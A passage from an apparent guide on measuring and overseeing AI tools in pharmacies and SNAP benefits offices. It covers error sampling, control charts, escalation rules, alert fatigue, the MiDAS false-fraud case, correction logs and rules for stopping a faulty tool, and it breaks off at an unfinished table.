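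The 30% error rate among flagged cases depends on which cases the tool flags, so it doesn't measure how accurate the office's work is overall. If the vendor loosens the cutoff so that the tool flags 2,000 cases, the share that are wrong might drop to 18%, and the office would appear to have improved even though caseworkers made as many errors as before.

The office can estimate how many errors the tool missed only by also sampling the 9,000 cases the tool didn't flag. If it samples 300 of those and finds 12 errors, it can estimate that the tool missed 360 errors in all. That would mean the tool caught 300 of 660 errors, or about 45%, though the interval is wide (roughly 33 to 59%).

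Error counts from appeals have the same weakness. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs counted more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence for disability claims in fiscal 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. Between those years, the department greatly expanded its use of a tool that collects and summarises medical records. The department denies that the tool causes errors, and an official told Congress that accuracy was improving. Both sides could be partly right. The counts come from appeal outcomes, so they depend on how many veterans file claims and how many of those appeal. A blind re-review of randomly chosen claims, some processed with the tool and some without, would be much better evidence of whether the tool causes errors.

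### Measuring misses with planted errors

Second readers miss some errors, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. An office can estimate how many they miss by giving them cases with known errors. If it plants 50 errors and the readers catch 40, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67 to 89%. The office can then correct its other figures. If the same readers found 12 errors among 300 minor cases, there were probably about 15, which would make the error rate about 5% rather than 4%.

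Planted errors must never enter real records, even briefly. Airport X-ray systems test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to pictures of bags, and a message reveals the test as soon as the screener responds. A pharmacy could do something similar with photographs. Between two real prescriptions, the screen could show an invented patient's prescription and a picture of the wrong tablets, so there would be no real bottle to hand over by mistake.

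A benefits office can put invented households into the re-review queue, which holds copies of decisions that have already taken effect. These households need identity numbers that can't belong to a real person, and the office has to block payments, notices and data matches for them. One person should keep a list of the invented households, remove them all at the end of the day, and confirm that none has produced a letter, payment or insurance claim.

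The usefulness of planted errors depends on how closely they resemble real ones. Errors copied from a log of near misses are more realistic than invented ones, but the log contains only errors that somebody caught, so the catch rate may be too high. Staff will also look harder than usual if they see a planted error in every tenth case, so the office should plant errors sparingly. It should also include invented error-free cases to count false alarms. It should report the catch rate for each type of error separately, since catching 40 out of 50 errors could mean catching 24 of 25 wrong incomes but only 16 of 25 missed exemptions.

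### Measuring misses with two readers

An office can also use real cases, without planted errors, to estimate how many errors it misses. Two people read the same sample separately, and a third confirms the errors each reports. Suppose the first reader finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists.

The second reader found 18 of the first reader's 30 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If the second reader's 24 errors are 60% of the total, there are 40 in all:

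30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the readers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so both missed about four. With numbers this small, the total number of errors could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to about 45. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate assumes that one reader's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other reader found it. Readers who had the same training, or who read the same misleading form, will often miss the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. If the sample also contained 20 cases in which the household had an exemption that neither reader knew about, the true total would be 60, but the formula would still give 40. The estimate can also be too high if one reader concentrates on income and the other on rent, because their lists will overlap less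 than chance would predict.

The two methods complement each other because an office can plant the kind of error it suspects both readers are missing. If both readers miss all five planted exemption errors, the estimate of 40 is almost certainly too low.

### A control chart for drift

A single month's sample gives a rate, and a control chart helps an office decide whether a later rate is really different. Suppose the office reviews 300 minor cases every month and usually finds 12 errors. Chance alone makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of

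√(300 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 3.4

The office draws one line at 12 and another three standard deviations higher, at about 22. If the error rate stayed at 4%, the count would reach 23 or more by chance in fewer than one month in 300, so a count that high is a good reason to investigate.

The upper line is slow to reveal a small change. If the true rate rises from 4% to 8%, a month's sample has about a 60% chance of crossing the line. If it rises to 6%, the chance is only about 14%, and the problem could go on for half a year. It helps to add a second rule that calls for an investigation if the count reaches 19 in two months out of three. With monthly counts of 11, 14, 9, 20, 19 and 24, the second rule would prompt an investigation in the fifth month and the upper line in the sixth.

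The office should mark new model versions, changes in the law and new staff on the chart, since a jump right after one of them is easier to explain. It should investigate each grave error without waiting for a pattern, because at a rate of 2%, there could be about 13 in a sample of 300 before the count crossed the chart's upper line.

Most systems also record the share of the tool's outputs that staff change, which is easy to plot. If that share falls from 8% to 3%, the tool may have improved or staff may have stopped reading its output, and the blind sample shows which of these happened.

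### How SNAP samples its own errors

SNAP has run a sampling system called quality control for decades. Each month, a computer picks cases at random, and state reviewers work out what each household should have received. FOX 5 NY's *USDA*, a news report on the 2025 figures, puts the total at 50,000 files a year across all states, an average of about 940 for each of the 53 state agencies, or fewer than 80 a month. According to the State of Michigan, federal staff then check the state's findings in about half of these cases and use the results to set the official error rates. States must correct the errors they find, so underpaid households get the difference and overpaid ones must repay it.

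State reviewers have a stake in the error rates they report. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle US Justice Department claims that they had used a consultant's methods to make their error rates look lower. An office that samples its own AI tool faces the same temptation on a smaller scale, so its reviewers shouldn't report to the manager who bought the tool.

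The SNAP payment error rate fell from 10.93% in fiscal 2024 (USDA, 2025) to 10.62% in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026). FOX 9's *SNAP payment errors hit $10.1B nationwide, surpassing federal threshold* puts the errors at $10.1 billion. That total includes underpayments, so it isn't the amount the government lost. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* explains that the error rate doesn't measure fraud, since it leaves out many common kinds, such as thieves copying benefit cards.

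Small errors don't count toward the official SNAP payment error rate. Soar's *MDHHS outlines plan to cut Michigan SNAP payment errors after federal changes*, a summary of a legislative hearing, gives a threshold of roughly $57. An isolated overpayment of $20 a month therefore doesn't change the rate, though the household may still owe the money.

Quality control draws a separate sample for denials and closures, which the payment error rate doesn't cover. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services says its reviews also check whether it was right to deny, end or suspend benefits. The official case and procedural error rate counts both wrong decisions and procedural faults, such as a notice that doesn't explain the decision properly. A state that wants to know how often it denies eligible households has to count those denials separately.

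Keeping the two rates separate matters when judging an AI tool. Suppose a tool's flags lead caseworkers to deny 100 households they would otherwise have approved, and 40 of those were eligible. The payment error rate will fall because 60 improper payments are no longer made. The 40 wrongful denials can appear only in the other sample.

### What the error rate will cost states

From October 1, 2027, a state's payment error rate will decide how much of its SNAP benefits it has to pay for.

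| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

WLRN puts the maximum share at 15 to 25%, but the State of Michigan and FOX 9 both put it at 15%. For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates. According to a Brookings analysis that Blake cites, 35 states could have to pay based on their 2025 rates.

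Because of the steps, a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would pay $100 million with an error rate of 7.9% and $200 million with a rate of 8.1%. A sample of 940 cases is too small to distinguish reliably between those two rates.

The incentive reverses for states with the highest error rates. Those with rates above about 13.3% get a delay of up to two years before they have to contribute. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed* calls this unfair to states that pay more accurately. Florida's official 2025 rate of 12.97% is just too low to qualify. WLRN reports that the state won't have to contribute until fiscal 2030 if its final 2026 rate is above 13.3%. That delay could save Florida as much as $2 billion over two years.

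The official rates may also change without any change in what households receive. The law gives states 120 days to adopt new rules before mistakes in applying them count. USDA counted the 120 days from July 2025, when the law passed, and issued its guidance on noncitizens on October 31, one day before the period ended. On September 17, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the period can't begin until USDA has issued its instructions (Michigan Public, *Michigan and 21 other states win suit against Trump's USDA*, 2026). In November, USDA told states they could recalculate their rates. If a state bought an AI tool in 2026 and then reports a lower rate, some of the drop may come from this recalculation.

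### AI review before payment

The national sample measures errors but prevents few of them, since reviewers look at benefits that households have already received. Several states have therefore bought software that checks for errors before payment or ranks cases for review. In November 2026, Proof News published Rebecca Plevin's investigation of these tools, *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*. Plevin told Marketplace that automating safety-net programs carries risks. Most of the public figures are in Blake's account of the investigation.

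| State | Tool | Published result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules | 17,500 reads in three months and $150,000 in potential errors | Mistaken flags and missed errors |
| Nevada | SAS Payment Integrity, about $1 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments, found in the first two months | Cases reviewed, underpayments and missed errors |
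| West Virginia | The same SAS product, nearly $900,000 | None yet; full operation expected by early 2027 | – |
| Florida | Machine learning from an outside vendor, $4 million budgeted | None yet | – |

#### Michigan

States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told legislators in March that the tool would let the department scan every case before payment and concentrate on those most likely to be wrong. If the 17,500 reads were targeted this way, they are a sample of suspicious cases and can't be used to estimate the state's error rate.

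Blake links the $150,000 to all 17,500 reads, while Michigan Public links it to about 1,500 of them. Either way, the figure is hard to judge without knowing how much error the cases contained. Suppose benefits in the 17,500 cases averaged $350 a month, or about $6.1 million in total. Michigan's payment error rate was nearly 10% in 2025, so a random set of cases this size would contain roughly $600,000 in errors. By that estimate, the tool found a quarter of that amount. It could have done much better, because some errors counted in the official rate arise after approval, when a household's circumstances change, and a review before payment can't catch those. It could also have done worse, because "potential" errors include mistaken flags, and targeted cases should contain more errors than random ones.

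The state hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. Its main assurance is that a person makes the decision. Erin Stover, a department spokesperson, told Proof News that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. But in the trials with pharmacists and caseworkers, people with that responsibility still followed a good deal of wrong advice.

Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, described a different problem to States Newsroom. Fraud is rare, so software that looks for it has few examples to learn from and tends to produce many false positives. Knezek said the tool targets cases "most likely for fraud", but most of the errors that count against the state are honest mistakes. A reviewer who expects fraud may treat a missing pay stub as deceit, so the second reader should record whether each error was the agency's mistake, the household's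 mistake, or deliberate deception.

Michigan used its MiDAS unemployment system without checking a sample of its early findings. When the state later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, it concluded that 93% didn't involve fraud. If the findings from the first weeks were similar, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have shown that most were wrong, and one person could have reviewed that sample in a few days.

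In *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan asks the state for test results, audit logs, records of false outputs, and accuracy figures for applicants with limited English. It also asks how many reviewed applications ended in approval, denial or a new benefit amount, and whether staff can see the tool's reasoning. These records could show how the tool behaves when it flags a case. They won't show what it misses unless the state has already sampled unflagged cases, since public records law can't make the state collect a new sample.

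#### Nevada and Florida

Nevada's tool gives each benefit decision a monthly risk score, based on how likely it is to be wrong and how much money is involved. SAS (2026), the vendor, says this helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments. According to Blake, the state says the tool hasn't led to any wrongful denials or delays. The state could know this only if someone had re-reviewed the denials and closures that followed a high score.

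SAS also expects the model to become more precise as it takes in more data, but that depends on which data it gets. If staff review only high-scoring cases, the model learns whether those scores were right but nothing about the errors it scored low. If staff also reviewed a random sample of low-scoring cases, the model could learn from those errors too.

Nevada is introducing continuous income checks at the same time as the risk scores, and it hopes the two together will cut its error rate by up to two points. If the rate falls, nobody will be able to tell from it which of the two worked.

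Florida signed its contract with the vendor, Executive Information Solutions, on September 11, so the state's preliminary error rates through May 2026 can't measure the tool's effect. The rate was 14.49% through March, 14.52% through April and 14.61% through May. WLRN reports that the state's effort to lower errors "appears to have had the opposite effect", but the rise could easily be due to chance. With about 80 cases a month, chance alone can move a single month's rate by several percentage points, and the running average rose by 0.12 points.

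Florida also had 22% fewer people on SNAP in July 2026 than a year earlier. Some will have found work, and others will have lost eligibility under the new law. The payment error rate doesn't measure how many of those who left were still eligible. WLRN reported that in August seven members of Congress from Florida asked the state what safeguards it planned for the AI project. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports the same worry among advocates elsewhere.

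### Samples that would settle the question

A state could answer most of these questions with four samples, each reviewed blind.

| Random sample | What it would show |
|---|---|
| 300 flagged cases | How often a flag is mistaken |
| 300 unflagged cases | How many errors the tool misses |
| 300 denials, closures and cuts that followed a flag | How often the tool contributes to a wrongful loss of benefits |
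| 300 denials, closures and cuts without a flag | How often staff make the same mistake unaided |

Within each sample, the state should divide cases by household size. Knezek told legislators that one- and two-person households have the most errors, while the largest dollar errors come from bigger households. Without this division, a sample could contain too few large households to measure the most expensive errors. The state should also draw extra cases from applicants who need an interpreter, and weight them so that they don't skew the total.

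These samples still wouldn't show whether the tool makes final decisions more accurate, because caseworkers might have caught the same errors without it. To find out, the state could choose at random which caseworkers see the flags, much as the Colorado trial did with its risk score for families. The other caseworkers would review households as they do now.

Suppose 12% of ordinary decisions are wrong and the state hopes the tool will reduce this to 9%. The state would need to re-review about 1,640 cases in each group, and in practice somewhat more, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an hour per case, this would take around 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of work for one person. Michigan's tool read more than five times that many cases in three months. The reviewers' time might cost $150,000 to $200,000, a fraction of what Florida has budgeted for its tool. The results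 should include wrongful denials and days of delay as well as dollars saved.

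## Escalating doubtful cases, correcting errors and stopping the tool

A technician who doubts a label on a Friday evening, after the prescriber has gone home, needs to know who decides, how soon, and what the patient should do in the meantime. An error rate won't help her with that. Her pharmacy also needs a plan for errors that nobody caught in time, and a limit beyond which it turns the tool off.

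### An escalation rule

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more knowledge or authority. An escalation rule should specify when to escalate, who takes the case, the deadline for an answer, and what happens until then. The deadlines in this section are examples.

| Trigger | Example | Who decides | Deadline | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee and the tool disagree, and the original document doesn't settle it | A faxed prescription could say "daily" or "weekly" | The pharmacist, after calling the prescriber | Before the next dose is due | The label doesn't print |
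| Evidence is missing | A household's second pay stub hasn't arrived | The caseworker's supervisor | Two working days before the legal deadline | Any current benefit continues |
| The drug is on the high-risk list | Methotrexate | The pharmacist, who checks the reason for treatment | Same day | Depends on the drug |
| The decision would hurt the household | Closing a case | A second merit worker | Before the notice goes out | The benefit continues |
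| Nobody has tested the tool on this kind of case | A label in Vietnamese | The person responsible for the tool | End of the shift | Staff do the task without the tool |

An employee can see all of these triggers on the screen or in the file. A rule to escalate "if unsure" would depend on people noticing their own doubt, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. An office that has tested its tool's confidence scores can add a low score as a trigger.

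Most disagreements with the tool don't need escalation. If a pay stub plainly covers two weeks and the tool recorded it as one, the caseworker corrects the figure and carries on.

The rota must name the person who decides escalated cases, and a deputy. USDA's automation memo describes phone agents in Georgia that flag reported household changes for a merit worker to review. Such flags are useful only if someone is responsible for clearing them. If the deadline passes without an answer, the case should go to the deputy, and the person who escalated it should stay responsible until somebody accepts it.

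The person reviewing an escalated case should first get the original document and a neutral question, such as "What frequency does this say?" If the message begins "The AI says daily, is that right?", the second opinion is no longer independent.

### What happens while a case waits

For some medicines, waiting until someone resolves a doubt is more dangerous than the doubt itself. A person with type 1 diabetes who runs out of insulin can become critically ill within a day or so, so the pharmacy should keep calling until it reaches the prescriber or an on-call colleague. If it can't reach either, it should look for a lawful way to supply enough insulin for the next few days. Methotrexate for arthritis is taken weekly, and a day's delay usually does little harm, but taking it daily can kill. The pharmacy should hold it until it has confirmed the frequency.

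Most states let a pharmacist, but not a technician, decide to dispense an emergency supply of a medicine the patient already takes when the prescriber can't be reached. The limit is often 72 hours, though some states allow much more, and many controlled drugs don't qualify. Ohio widened its rule after Kevin Houdeshell died in January 2014. He had been unable to renew an expired insulin prescription over the New Year holiday. For the most tightly controlled prescription drugs, such as oxycodone, federal law lets a pharmacist dispense part of the prescription if the patient or prescriber asks and state law allows it. The pharmacist must supply the rest within 30 days of the prescription date.

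A partial supply also limits how much harm an undiscovered error can do. If a pharmacy dispenses six methotrexate tablets instead of 24 and the label wrongly says "daily", the patient takes one normal weekly dose on the first day and then runs out. This gives the pharmacy a second chance to find the mistake. But it doesn't help to dispense fewer tablets if they may be the wrong drug, or if even one dose at the doubtful strength could be harmful.

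For households already receiving SNAP, the safer default is usually to keep paying. Suppose a tool flags households that receive $350 a month, 30% of the flags are right, and a typical error is a $100 overpayment. Paying everyone in full for another month costs an average of $30 per flagged household. Holding the payments leaves each of these households without $350 for food, though 70% of them were due the full amount and the other 30% were due $250.

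Federal rules normally require a state to give a household at least 10 days' notice before cutting or ending its benefits. If the household asks for a hearing within that time, the state keeps paying the old amount until the hearing decision or the end of the certification period, unless the household declines this. The household may have to repay the difference if it loses, so the caseworker should explain the choice.

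New applicants have no existing benefit to rely on. The state has 30 days to process most applications and seven days for households with almost no income or savings. In the seven-day cases, it must verify the applicant's identity but can postpone most other proof until after the first payment. A pay stub that the tool flags as doubtful is therefore no reason for a merit worker to miss the deadline.

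### Staffing the queue

Escalation works only if the people who receive the cases have time for them. Suppose an office handles 2,000 cases a day, escalates 6% of them, and needs 10 minutes for each:

2,000 × 0.06 × 10 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

If calls, meetings and breaks leave each reviewer five hours a day for this work, the office needs four reviewers, plus someone to cover when one is ill.

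Twenty hours a day is too few, because the number of cases varies. If 3,000 cases arrive on the first of the month, staff will escalate 180. Reviewers with 20 hours can handle 120, and the other 60 will wait. On an ordinary day, 120 new escalated cases take up all 20 hours, so the backlog never clears. With 24 hours, reviewers can handle 144 cases a day, which leaves a backlog of 36 that they can clear over the next day and a half.

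The 6% is an assumption, and each office has to measure its own rate. For comparison, *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* reports that pharmacists at two hospitals dispensed about 464,000 prescriptions a month between 2012 and 2018 and made suggestions on about 0.3% of them. If a pharmacy's AI tool prompts staff to question 6% of prescriptions, most of those questions may be unnecessary.

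### What overload does to reviewers

When reviewers fall behind, they can let cases wait or spend less time on each. Shorter reviews are harder for a manager to see than a backlog. Suppose that 30 of the 120 escalated cases contain an error, and that reviewers catch 80% of these errors, or 24, when they spend 10 minutes on each case. A worried manager then loosens the triggers, so that staff escalate 240 cases, which contain 36 errors. With the same 20 hours, reviewers have five minutes per case. If they now catch only half of the errors, they find 18, six fewer than when staff escalated half as many cases.

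The catch rates in that example are invented, but medication alerts show what can happen when software interrupts people too often. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as declining responsiveness to a type of alert after repeated exposure. In one study the review describes, prescribers at two large academic medical centers overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

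A high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because many alerts are irrelevant. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, physicians in an emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, so they apparently still used some judgement.

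*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted half of all first alerts would accept only about 17% of fourth alerts. Acceptance also fell by about 10% when the share of repeated alerts rose by 5%.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to process, or they may become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. An overloaded reviewer needs fewer cases or more colleagues, while a desensitised one may have enough time but needs the office to remove repeated alerts, for instance by recording that a patient has safely taken two interacting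 drugs together for years.

Most of these figures come from people who prescribe medicines, and pharmacists or caseworkers may respond differently. *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey in Nebraska, provides some direct evidence from pharmacists. A third of them said they had been involved in an error in the previous six months, and they attributed most of the problems to workload. People may prefer to blame their workload rather than themselves, but a manager who hears this from a third of the staff should at least check how many hours they work.

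To avoid overloading reviewers, an office can record how often each trigger leads to a correction. If "missing evidence" produces 50 escalations a day and one correction, the office should narrow that trigger before changing the one for methotrexate. If a backlog still builds, reviewers should take cases in order of how soon harm could occur. A household whose benefits end tomorrow should come before an older case about a $20 overpayment.

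### MiDAS

Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, shows how much damage automation can do when the default is to punish someone who hasn't answered. Unlike an assistant used by staff, MiDAS could accuse a person of fraud, impose a penalty and start collecting the money without any employee looking at the case. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five of the accused, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed decision rules, which the court called logic trees.

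1. MiDAS found a discrepancy, such as a difference between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14.
3. If no reply came, MiDAS concluded that the person had lied on purpose. It reached the same conclusion about people who did reply if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said that any mistake was unintentional.
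4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, it had the state and federal tax authorities divert their refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

The court's account shows that the extra charge was a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, rather than the 400% interest Michigan Public describes. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, because she hadn't answered a questionnaire posted to her online account. It had posted the questionnaire in May 2014, almost a year after her benefits ended.

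#### How many people it accused

The automated accusations ran from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the state's fraud cases from that period involved 49,910 people. Appeals settled only 4,955 cases. The state then reviewed the 62,784 cases in which the person had been penalised and hadn't appealed.

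| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of some of the cases. Neither figure means that the agency had paid all of these people correctly. The Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS couldn't judge intent, so it accused people of fraud for ordinary mistakes.

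The second row matters more for tools that staff use. An investigator had handled those cases, and the state still reversed 44% of the findings. The lower rate might mean that investigators stopped some bad accusations, or that they received stronger cases. But the court found that staff could make fraud determinations using the same logic trees, which counted an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and staff who have to apply a tool's rule can't correct a fault in it.

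A consultant to the state, CSG, had recommended that MiDAS only suggest decisions and that an examiner review them. Under that plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer, but not to agree with it. A benefits office could easily copy this flaw, and tired staff would then agree because it takes less work. It would be safer to require a second person's approval for every accusation and let a single examiner drop a case.

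#### How long correction took

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman on December 3, 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed online in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It did not declare the findings void until September 30, 2015, almost ten months after its demand. It then returned his money.

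A state audit put the appeals backlog at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August but did not finish reviewing the old ones until August 2017. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that the state had refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of roughly $520, and was still looking for about 500 others.

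The $20 million settlement of Bauserman's class action was separate from those refunds. It covered only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, because the others had missed the deadline to sue (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). The agency estimated that it had wrongly accused about 40,000 people (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). About 3,000 people shared the settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The court gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after Bauserman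 sued.

By then some of the harm could not be undone. Carr describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, had cars repossessed, and kept failing credit checks long afterwards.

### Correcting an error and finding the others

The first step after finding an error is to protect the person it affects. If a methotrexate label is wrongly marked "daily", the pharmacist calls the patient immediately, asks how many tablets they have taken, and arranges medical help with the prescriber. The pharmacist can wait an hour before working out whether the tool, the technician or the prescriber caused the error.

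In a benefits office, a merit worker corrects the case and restores what the household lost. Federal rules require a state to restore benefits lost through its own errors even if the household hasn't asked, but generally for no more than the 12 months before someone reported or discovered the loss. If an office finds a mistake after 18 months, the household may lose six months of benefits for good, so it is urgent to find other cases with the same cause.

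Suppose an employer changes the layout of its pay stubs, and a document-reading tool then mistakes two weeks' pay for one week's. If the error affects 30 employees, correcting one household's income leaves the other 29 with the same problem. The office should review every pay stub from that employer that the tool has read since the change, including those from households that never complained. If it finds the same mistake with a second employer, it should review all stubs with a similar layout.

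Each affected household then needs a notice that explains what went wrong, what the office has changed, how much it will pay and when, and whom to call. One message may not reach them. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff in the Michigan class action, missed the agency's messages because it sent them to an online account he had stopped using after his benefits ended. When the agency reconsidered the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, the letter telling her came back as undeliverable. In a 2017 legal agreement, the agency promised to send fraud determinations by mail as well as email and to delay collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). An office should also telephone, and keep a list of everyone it hasn't reached.

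If the error was an overpayment, the notice shouldn't imply dishonesty, because an AI flag shows at most that a figure may be wrong. SNAP rules treat deliberate violations separately from other errors, and a state can't disqualify someone for a deliberate violation without a hearing, a court decision or the person's signed waiver.

Finally, the office records the error and reports it to whoever can prevent similar errors. The vendor needs to know because its other customers' tools may have the same fault. Pharmacies can report errors to ISMP's national program, and state law may require more. In California, for example, a pharmacist must tell both the patient and the prescriber if the patient took the wrong medicine or an error caused a clinically significant delay in treatment.

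### The log that makes correction possible

An office can find related errors only if it recorded what the tool did. Here is what a log might contain for the misread pay stub.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Scan of the stub, with the employer's name | Finds other stubs from the same employer |
| Output | "$1,240, weekly" | Shows what the tool got wrong |
| Version | Reader 4.2, instructions of May 3 | Finds everything the same version read |
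| Source | The "pay period" box on the stub | Shows which part it misread |
| Person | The caseworker's ID, or "automatic" | Shows whether anyone confirmed it |
| Reason | "Matches stub" | Shows what the caseworker claims to have checked |

Each entry also needs a time. The office can then use these fields to pull the 30 affected stubs in minutes. Otherwise, it might have to reread a year's 20,000 stubs, which would take about 670 hours at two minutes each.

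The "person" field needs particular care, because software that fills in an employee's name whenever they are logged in would destroy the evidence of whether a person or the computer took a step. In MiDAS's records, the word "batch" beside a step meant that the computer had taken it. An agency witness reviewed Mendyk's file and concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the log showed "batch" at each stage, with changes seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In a case like this, the log is better evidence than anyone's memory or belief about how the process works.

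The office should keep the log for as long as someone could need it to appeal or recover benefits. Federal rules require states to keep SNAP records for three years. Because the log contains names, incomes or prescriptions, only people who investigate errors or appeals should be able to search it. Carr writes that when people challenged MiDAS's accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence. If an office can't show why it took an adverse action, it should reverse that action.

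### When to stop the tool

The office should write its stop rules before it starts using the tool, when nobody has to defend a decision to launch it. One rule should stop the tool after a single error if the error is so serious that waiting for a second would be reckless. In a pharmacy, that could be any draft that tells a patient to take a weekly medicine every day. The rule should apply even if the pharmacist catches the error, because another pharmacist might miss it.

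A rule that stops the tool after a single error has to be narrow. In the earlier sampling example, the benefits office had about 100 errors a month in cases where a mistake could close the case or cut a benefit. If each of these errors stopped the tool, it would hardly ever run. The office could limit the rule to errors such as closing a case based on another person's records, and use the error rate in a sample to decide when other errors should stop the tool.

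That rate needs a limit that allows for chance. In the earlier control chart, the office expected 12 errors in a monthly sample of 300. If the error rate doubled, stopping the tool at 16 errors, a rate just above 5%, would catch the change in about 97% of months. But that limit would also stop an unchanged tool in about 15% of months, or nearly twice a year. Waiting for the chart's upper line would avoid nearly all of these false stops but would often miss the doubling. The lower limit is better if staff can easily work without the tool for a few days.

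The error rate at which an office stops the tool should also depend on how often staff make errors without it. If staff alone make errors in 6% of cases, stopping the tool when its error rate reaches 5% would probably increase the number of errors. The office might still stop it if the tool's errors did more harm than the staff's.

Anyone who sees a grave error should be able to stop the case, and someone on every shift should have the authority to turn off the tool without asking the vendor or the director. In a later ruling in *Cahoo*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts that the agency's director ordered the automatic findings turned off after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. By then the system had been running for 22 months. An agency lawyer testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees earlier and that his advice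 wasn't followed, though the record doesn't show clearly whether it reached that director or her predecessor. The U.S. Department of Labor later found that the automated determinations violated federal regulations.

The courts didn't hold those managers personally liable. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court concluded that the remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. An office therefore shouldn't rely on the threat of lawsuits to make someone act. If it puts a limit in writing, a junior employee can cite that limit as the reason for acting.

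The stop should cover every use of the tool that shares the fault. If the tool misreads Spanish prescriptions, the pharmacy can turn it off for those and keep using it for English ones, but only after checking that the English drafts don't have the same problem. If nobody knows the cause, staff should turn off the whole tool. Before turning it back on, the pharmacy or benefits office should find the cause, correct the affected cases, and retest the repaired version as it would any new one.

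None of this works without a manual fallback. If a tool saves three minutes on each of 2,000 cases a day, turning it off adds 100 hours of work a day. An office that has already cut those hours from its budget will find reasons to leave a faulty tool running. An office needs a list of work that can wait, people it can call in, and current paper or on-screen forms that don't depend on the vendor. It should also practise, for example by having staff work without the tool for half a day each quarter while someone counts the cases they finish and reviews a sample for errors. If they finish only 600 of the usual 1,000, the office knows how large a backlog to expect. The errors may also show which skills staff have lost since the tool arrived.

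## Complete workflows for four tasks

The right mix of tests, checks, samples and stop rules depends on the task. The table gives a full workflow for four tasks: drafting directions for weekly methotrexate, comparing pill images on an ordinary refill, answering a policy question during a SNAP interview, and raising a flag that could delay or close a SNAP case.

The letters show the basis for each choice. T means an experiment with working professionals, R means a law or regulation, and J means judgement, including advice from bodies such as ISMP. The numbers marked J are starting points, and each office should work out its own.

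| | Methotrexate label | Pill image on a refill | Policy answer | Flag on a SNAP case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
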